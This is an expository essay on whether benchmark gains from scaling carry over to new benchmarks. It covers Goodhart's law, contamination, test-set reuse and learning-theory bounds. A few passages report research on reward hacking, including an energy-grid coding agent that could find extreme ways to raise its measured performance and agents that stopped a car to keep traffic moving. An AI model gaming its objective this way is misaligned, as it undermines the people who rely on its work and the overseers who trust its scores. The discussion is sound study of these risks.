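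They did not study benchmarks, but their idea applies to benchmarks by analogy. People trust a benchmark because scores have tracked useful work in the models they know. A larger model made the same way may remain similar enough for that relation to hold, while a new kind of training could break it. This fits several findings. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size moved it along the usual line relating ordinary accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy. In the experiments on loss, changing the training data produced a new curve, but changing the model's size did not.

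A correlation is also more likely to last if its cause keeps operating. Heavier objects have more protons and neutrons because of basic physics, so the relation still holds when an engineer builds something unusually heavy. A model that understands programs better should improve at both a coding benchmark and useful work if both depend on that understanding, but if the score depends on remembering particular repairs, a higher score is no reason to expect better work on a new project.

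### When improving both is no longer possible

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain proxy failure geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe an agent by how often it takes each action in each situation. All the possible agents form a shape with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which that reward increases. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction increases both at first. Once the agent reaches a face, it can increase the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

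An invented example in two dimensions shows how this happens. A developer has three months to divide between teaching a model mathematics (x months) and teaching it the test's format (y months). The goal is x, and the proxy is x + 2y. The proxy rises fastest if the developer spends two months on format for every month on mathematics. When the time runs out, x is 1 and y is 2, so the goal is 1 and the proxy is 5. The developer can then raise the proxy further only by replacing mathematics with format practice. If all three months go to format, the proxy reaches 6 and the goal falls back to 0.

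With a better proxy, such as 2x + y, the developer would instead replace format practice with mathematics in the last step, and the goal would rise to 3.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses square by square, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. The fall was less likely when the two rewards pointed in similar directions. They also devised a rule for stopping before any fall, given a limit on the angle between the rewards. The rule worked in every case, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

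They did not study larger models, but the example suggests one way scale could help. With six months instead of three, the developer could reach a proxy of 6 with 1.2 months of mathematics and 2.4 months of format practice, which would give a goal of 1.2 instead of 0. More resources postpone the conflict between proxy and goal, but a developer who fully maximized the proxy would still finish with a goal of 0.

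### Two opposite predictions about capability

The strongest form of Goodhart's law is that effective optimisation of a proxy leads to worse results on the true goal than no optimisation at all. The argument generalises from overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on others. This is wrong as a universal claim. The true reward fell in fewer than a fifth of the cases Karwowski and colleagues studied, and years of lowering pretraining loss have produced much more capable models.

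The comparison with overfitting, however, leads to a prediction about size. Suppose we fit a curve to ten data points. A curve with four adjustable parameters can't pass through all of them, so it follows the general trend. One with ten parameters can pass through every point, but often only by swinging wildly in between. One with 10,000 can pass through every point and still be smooth. Harm should therefore be greatest when a model has barely enough capacity to fit the proxy, and making it much larger should help. This prediction is consistent with the success of large models, but it concerns new examples from the same source as the training data, and a future benchmark may require something else.

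In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) predict that greater capability will eventually do harm. They consider an agent that pursues a fixed proxy defined by outcomes, such as few power cuts, rather than by its actions. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will do worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the disaster and produces useful results.

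In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An incompetent agent could hardly cause a disaster, because it would struggle to get a single change accepted, but a very capable one could find extreme ways to improve its measured performance.

This theory predicts that the real result first rises with capability and then falls. Some of Pan and colleagues' agents did this, including the large ones that stopped a car to keep the traffic moving. Benchmark results for language models show no general decline, but they are a weak test of the theory, because a model answering exam questions has few ways to affect the world, and developers keep replacing the benchmarks, so the objective is not fixed. Marklund and colleagues describe most known examples of reward hacking as benign, and their warning is about systems with much more freedom and ability than a model taking a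 test.

### Structure, function and randomness

The typology that prompted the LessWrong reader's question treats every proxy failure as a mistake about causes. Mateusz describes a chain from an intervention to a target to a measure of that target. For a benchmark the chain is

training choice → ability → score

Contamination adds a path that skips ability:

training choice → memorised answers → score

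A model can score higher on a future benchmark only through greater ability. Training on the test task is harder to classify, because it can teach both useful methods and tricks that work only on similar tests.

Decision-makers can be wrong about the structure (which things affect which), the function (how strongly they do so) or the randomness (how much chance matters). Each mistake can arise in three ways. They may have misunderstood the system from the start, the system may have changed since they studied it, or their own intervention may have changed it. Applied to benchmarks, the nine combinations could look like this:

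| Mistake about | Wrong from the start | Conditions changed | The developer's action changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Nobody notices test questions in the training data | A private test leaks onto the web | The developer starts training on the test |
| Function | The developer assumes that every point reflects the same amount of ability | Customers begin to need different skills | Training pushes scores into a range where mostly faulty questions remain |
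| Randomness | The developer underestimates luck on a short test | A new version has fewer questions | Keeping the best of many attempts favours lucky ones |

Mateusz also fits Garrabrant's variants into this scheme. The causal variant is a mistake about structure, and the extremal variant is one kind of mistake about function. In the adversarial variant, conditions change between learning and intervention. The regressional variant occurs when the intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the target.

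By that definition, contamination is regressional. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, regressional error is random noise, and contamination looks more like their example of a teacher who alters grades, which they class as causal. The label matters little in practice, because either way a developer has to find out whether a training choice can raise the score without raising ability.

### Which part does scale improve?

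In the typology, structure, function and randomness miscalibration are all mistakes in the decision-maker's beliefs, and training a larger model doesn't correct its developer's beliefs. For example, a developer who doesn't know that benchmark questions have leaked won't find out by adding parameters.

Scale is best described as changing the function in the real causal system that relates training to ability, because training produces more ability with more parameters, data and computation. Larger models also memorised more from the same number of planted copies, so scale can strengthen the path from training to benchmark scores that bypasses ability.

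The structure stays the same because both paths still exist. Some evidence suggests that scale reduces randomness. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, randomly chosen training settings worked well more often in larger models. But even the larger models were tiny, and the result doesn't show that luck matters less on benchmarks.

If scale raises ability by p points and familiarity by q points, the old score rises by p + q and the new score by p, assuming equally difficult tests and no noise. The share of the gain that carries over is

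p / (p + q)

In the earlier invented example, the large model led by 25 points in ability and 5 points in familiarity, so 83% of its lead carried over. If p were zero, a larger model would improve on the old benchmark but not on the new one, which is the pattern the reader associated with Goodhart's law. The typology helps identify p and q, but it can't be used to predict either.

### Do the theories leave out learning?

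Predicting p requires an account of how a learner generalises from its training examples to new tasks, which the theories of proxy failure mostly lack. In the tail results, every candidate already has a true value and an error, and nothing explains why training a larger model should produce a candidate with a higher true value. Karwowski and colleagues' agents plan in worlds whose rules they know completely, so they never have to generalise to an unfamiliar situation. The argument from overfitting is a partial exception because it includes the model's capacity.

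El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law but acknowledge that their discussion falls short of explaining it. To apply their theorems, one would need to know how ability and error are distributed among models that have already been through long training, and they leave that question open.

Some sceptics draw a stronger conclusion from Goodhart's law than it supports. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score can't show that a model will do well when the distribution changes. This is logically correct, but a high score can still be good evidence of success elsewhere without guaranteeing it. The ImageNet rankings carried over to new pictures, and the larger Qwen2.5 models predicted text from July 2026 better in every category.

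Defenders of these theories can reply that the theories are meant to explain when a measure will mislead, not how models learn. The theories predict misleading scores when developers search through many candidates using one small test, when the score can rise without any gain in ability, and when training produces a model very different from those for which the test was known to work.

These warnings have some experimental support. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) studied programs that automatically adjust the software around an AI agent to improve its results. The optimisers worked on one set of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 before the researchers introduced a second set. One optimiser, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set, but its benefit on the second was weak or negative. The paper also cites IFBench, a benchmark of instruction following, which showed that models trained on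 a small set of checkable requirements did poorly on unfamiliar ones. In both cases, developers had optimised for a narrow, fixed set of tasks.

The reply is fair, but the warnings are often too vague to predict the result in a particular case. SWE-2's training was specialised, so one might have expected part of its gain to disappear on the later benchmark, but none did. A defender of the warnings could answer that the training and the new benchmark required the same skills, but that explanation came after the result.

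Researchers could make the prediction more precise by training one copy of a model on material that closely resembles an existing benchmark and another copy on an equal amount of varied material, then testing both on a benchmark written afterwards. Theories of proxy failure predict that less of the first copy's gain will carry over to the new benchmark. Most of these theories would not predict whether the difference between the copies would grow or shrink if the model were ten times as large.

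## Why training on a proxy can still produce general ability

Learning theory covers some of what theories of proxy failure leave out, because it relates results on known examples to expected results on new ones. Part of the theory applies when developers choose between finished models, and part applies to training itself.

### Choosing by score is weak pressure

Suppose a developer has k finished models and tests each on the same n questions, a random sample from a large pool. A model's true accuracy is the share of the whole pool that it would get right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that one model's score is off by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of k scores is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

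ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score, including the highest, is within ε of its true value. The table uses 1,000 questions and a δ of 5%.

| Number of models | Largest error (ε) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 points |

The formula depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so the limit on the error when choosing from 10,000 models is less than twice the limit for a single model. Longer tests lower the limit. MMLU has 14,042 questions, according to Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, so its limit for 10,000 models is 2.1 points. The usual error is smaller than these upper limits. For the earlier invented example of ten equally good models and 100 questions, the formula gives a limit of 17 points, while the winner's score is typically about 7 points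 too high.

### Using the same test again and again

The formula assumes that the developer chose all k models before seeing any scores. Real developers use the scores to decide what to try next, which can do much more damage.

Suppose a developer submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees the score of each set. About half score below 50%, and the developer reverses every answer in those. For each question, the developer then chooses the answer that most of the 100 sets give. These combined answers will score about 60%, but the developer would still get only about 50% on new questions. Picking the best of the 100 sets would typically give 54%. With 1,000 sets, the combined answers would score about 79%.

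*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) notes that a strategy of this kind can inflate a score by up to roughly √(k/n), compared with roughly √(ln k/n) for models fixed in advance. The guarantee is weaker because each score on n questions can take n + 1 values, and a developer may react differently to each. After k rounds, the developer could have arrived at any of about (n + 1)^(k−1) models, and the bound has to cover all of them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that the guarantee becomes empty once the number of models reaches the number of test questions.

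Researchers once thought that reusing test data often led to overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence of it. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on a public part of the test data during the competition, then ranks them on a private part at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Among the top submissions, the effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy.

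One speech-recognition contest scored 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public examples, too few for the theoretical guarantee against overfitting to be useful. Yet the top tenth of submissions did about as well on the private examples, if anything slightly better. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had large gaps between public and private scores. Four of these had very small test sets, in one case because the data came from only seven people, and in the fifth the public and private examples differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

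Mania and colleagues offer one reason the damage was so small. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Similar models tend to be lucky on the same pictures, so testing another one gives a developer few new chances of a misleadingly high score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that the trick with random answers works less well when each question has many possible answers.

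Automated searches can try settings much faster than Kaggle contestants could. Even so, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of such searches.

A test score can still be misleading if the questions are in the training data. A large network can learn any pattern of answers, and 1,000 yes-or-no questions have 2^1000 possible patterns. With k = 2^1000, the formula gives an error of 59 points, so a model that would get half of all new questions right could score 100% on the test. The formula also applies only to new questions from the same pool, not to a future benchmark with a new kind of task.

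If a model's score falls by much more than ε on equally hard questions from the same pool, selection among finished models can't be the main cause. The largest drops on GSM1k, the private copy of GSM8K, were about 8 points. That is roughly the largest drop that choosing among 10,000 models on 1,000 questions could explain. Few developers have that many finished models, so training on the same or similar problems is a likelier cause.

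### Text that a model sees only a few times

Pretraining applies much more optimisation pressure than selection does, but a model can't easily lower its loss by memorising, because there is so much text and most of it appears in training only once or a few times.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) provides figures that show how hard it is for a model to memorise its training text. It studies compute-optimal models, whose size and amount of data give the lowest loss for the computation used. These models train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so if each parameter stores four bits, the model can hold only 0.2 bits per training token. Guessing at random among 50,000 possible tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, while a typical trained model has a loss of about 2.9. Memorising particular passages could account for at most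 0.2 bits of this nearly 13-bit reduction on average, and the rest must come from patterns that recur throughout the text.

Some of these patterns, such as common words and grammar, are shallow. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a model learns these early and moves on to facts, relations and more complex patterns, though they say researchers don't yet understand why the loss falls so regularly as this happens. A pattern such as the rules of addition also helps with sums that appear nowhere in the training text. When the text covers nearly every subject, a model can't get a very low loss by being good at only one, so a narrow objective can produce broad ability.

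The calculation averages over billions of tokens, so it doesn't rule out memorisation of individual passages. The experiments with planted copies showed that a model can still memorise a benchmark question that appears a hundred times.

### A guarantee that improves with size

Finzi and colleagues turn the same idea into a limit on how much worse a model can do on new tokens than on its training text:

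loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + Q

V is the number of possible tokens, and C is the model's complexity, which is approximately

C = ln 2 × (bits per parameter) × (parameters / training tokens)

To get a finite number of possible models, they round each parameter to a few bits, and Q is the resulting increase in loss. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The term √(2C) pays for mixing a little random guessing into the predictions, without which a single token with a probability of zero would make the loss infinite. With three bits per parameter, a typical case looks like this:

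| Term | Size (nats per token) | Change as models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.22 | none |
| √(2C) | 0.47 | none |
| Q | 0.10 | shrinks |
| Σ√C | 0.03 | shrinks |

Loss is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. The terms add up to 1.8 and the training loss is about 2, so the upper limit on the loss on new tokens is about 3.8. This is much lower than the 11 from random guessing, but far higher than the loss such models actually achieve.

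The team calculated the limit for Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, using four bits per parameter. The limit improved with model size only because the small terms shrank. The two large terms stayed the same because compute-optimal models of every size have the same ratio of parameters to tokens.

The large terms should probably shrink too. Finzi and colleagues use the way a model's loss fell during training to estimate how much information it has absorbed. The estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would then contain about three times the information, or a third as much per training token. For the Pythia models, this method gives a weaker guarantee than counting bits, but it should give a stronger one at roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters if the trend continues.

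Many current models train on far more text than is compute-optimal, which lowers C. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. At four bits per parameter, the two largest terms would total only about 0.07 nats, though rounding the parameters might raise this model's loss by more.

The guarantee is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It applies to predicting the next token in contexts like those of the training text, not to text from another source, whole answers that a model writes, or new tasks. It also doesn't explain why larger models reach a lower training loss, which Finzi and colleagues leave open. For future benchmarks, it rules out one worry, that a larger model's lower loss comes merely from memorising more text. The results on text from July 2026 support the same conclusion without relying on a theorem.

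### When the text runs out

The argument weakens if developers have to repeat their data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3%. To see what happens when data is scarce, they trained models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens.

With ordinary settings, repeating the training text too many times or using too many parameters made the loss on new text rise. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of repetitions tuned for each size. One would expect both effects if the models were memorising. Much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero during training, fixed the problem. With weight decay at up to 30 times the usual strength, larger models did better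 at every size tested.

Larger models help with repeated data only when they are trained suitably, and even then they were not the best use of the extra computation. Kim and colleagues estimated that a single model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43 on this data. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss.

The explanation from broad data would be doubtful if larger models began to do worse on new text of the same kind despite having seen each training text only once. Finzi and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text grow to make up most of the loss of compute-optimal models.

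### Fitting every example and still generalising

Networks can fit their training examples perfectly and still do well on new ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that many methods, including deep networks, now often work best with far more parameters than they need to fit the data exactly. This differs from older statistical theory, in which a complex model was a poor choice for limited data.

The curves fitted to ten data points in the previous section illustrate a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new examples first falls, then rises to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again. Beyond the peak, many solutions fit every training example, so the model's error on new examples depends on which solution training finds.

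A small example shows that gradient descent can favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. A model predicts a quantity as a × (first input) + b × (second input), and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a correct answer of 2. Any a and b that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including a = 1 and b = 1, but also a = 101 and b = −99. If gradient descent starts with both at zero, it changes them by equal amounts at each step because the two inputs are equal, so it ends with both at 1. On a new example with inputs 1 and 0.9, this solution predicts 1.9, while a = 101 and b = −99 predicts 11.9. Sutton's remark that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that work on new data is therefore wrong in at least this simple case.

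Learning theory has a general reason to prefer simple solutions. Before seeing any data, assign each possible solution a probability P, with higher values for solutions that have shorter descriptions. With m independent training examples, a standard result limits the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new examples of the same kind to

√((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

If k solutions have equal probability, ln(1/P) is ln k, and the formula is nearly the same as the one for choosing among k models. If a solution takes L bits to describe, ln(1/P) is about L × ln 2. With 100,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the gap is at most 5.9 points for a solution that takes 1,000 bits to describe. For one that takes a million bits, the limit is more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a huge network can have a strong guarantee if what it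 has learned is simple.

### How much does simplicity explain?

Double descent probably explains little about language-model pretraining, because a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with a training loss of 2 nats is far from fitting its data exactly. It is more relevant to fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

Poor settings may also partly cause the peak. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work on simpler models in which error falls steadily with size if regularisation, such as weight decay, has the right strength. Their own results fit this. With ordinary settings, the largest model they tried did worse and no second descent appeared, but with stronger weight decay there was no peak.

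The preference for simple solutions is relevant more widely, but it is hard to establish for large models. Researchers usually can't measure the length of a network's shortest description, so they find some description and use its length as an upper limit. Treating whole documents as the independent examples adds to the difficulty, because modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A meaningful guarantee then requires shrinking the model more than a hundredfold, which ruins its performance. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimate of how much information a model contains doesn't explain why the amount is so low.

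Even if training favours simple solutions, the simplest may be a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. A preference for simplicity helps when learning the real task is the simplest way to score well. Varied training data makes that more likely because few shortcuts work on all of it.

Researchers could test whether simplicity makes networks generalise by comparing networks that fit the same data equally well but differ in how much they can be compressed. If the less compressible ones did just as well on new examples, simplicity would not explain why the others generalise.

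### One number behind many scores

The explanations so far concern new examples of familiar tasks. A larger model might also do well on a new kind of task if many tasks depend on the same abilities.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for such abilities in the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%. All the benchmarks contributed to the first component, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming.

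Within each model family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

capability = θ × log C + ν

C is the computation, while θ and ν differ between model families. An S-shaped curve then converts the capabilities into a score on another task. Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and, using only GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, accurately predicted how it would do as an agent. This is closer to the LessWrong reader's question than the guarantees above, because working as an agent is quite unlike answering exam questions. However, they needed other models' scores on the agent tasks to fit the curve, and no such scores exist for a benchmark nobody has written yet.

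Later work has found the same kind of structure in newer models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compiled a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the entries filled. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, one component explained 78% to 90% of the variation and two explained more than 91%. They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only older models' results and five scores from each new model. Half of the predictions were within 4.83 points of the actual scores.

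### What the single factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a weaker common factor in benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explains about half the variation in scores. The second, which contrasts agentic tasks with vision and advanced mathematics, is only borderline significant. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which dominate one end of the second component.

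The share of variation in scores that one factor explains also depends on which models one compares, even when the tests and the way models learn stay the same. In an invented example, each score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to that test, and each specific skill has a standard deviation of 10 points across models. Among a mixture of weak and strong models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points. Any two tests then have a correlation of 0.8, and one factor explains 84% of the variation in five tests. Among close competitors, whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation is 0.2 and the share is 36%.

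Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation in four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models from late 2024 and 2025. He suggests that reasoning models have become more specialised. However, the later group contained only four models, and a narrower range of ability could also have lowered the percentage.

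A single scale also looks inadequate when it includes people, whose strengths are quite different from those of models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) includes human test-takers, who find visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions hard. Four separate skills predicted missing scores much better than one. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the analysis found a consistent set of skills only with added assumptions about the order of human groups and successive models.

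### Ability or shared training targets?

A common factor in benchmark scores could have several causes. Epoch AI describes two. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores still rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Krakauer adds that models train on overlapping text from the internet and that companies optimise for the same known benchmarks, either of which could also create a common factor.

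In the deep world, a larger model should do better even on a test that no developer expected. In the contingent world, it should do better only if its training happened to cover the skills the test requires, and each further improvement takes separate work.

Ruan and colleagues' results somewhat favour the deep explanation. The models they studied had only been pretrained, so developers had not yet taught them each skill separately in post-training, and the factor tracked computation within families. However, pretraining data can still contain material chosen for its effect on benchmark scores. Rankings also agree more after models receive equal practice. This is further evidence for shared ability, because it suggests that unequal preparation had been hiding a common order rather than creating one.

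Epoch AI sees its second component as modest evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became very good at it but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The ARC-AGI games are also hard to square with a purely deep explanation, since models that scored high on most other tests initially scored below 1% on them.

Most of the evidence fits the view that models have both a broad ability that grows with computation and narrower skills that depend on what developers choose to teach. Broad ability was clearly the larger part in older base models. The balance is less certain in the leading models of 2026, because developers now spend much more on post-training and the models are closer in ability.

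Epoch AI proposes checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the common factor. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret. Benchmarks also get more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones give a biased picture. Developers could run a cleaner test by giving one copy of a model extra training in a single field, such as chemistry, and measuring whether its scores in law or music also rise. If those scores repeatedly failed to rise, even in large models, the common factor would come more from shared training targets than from shared ability.
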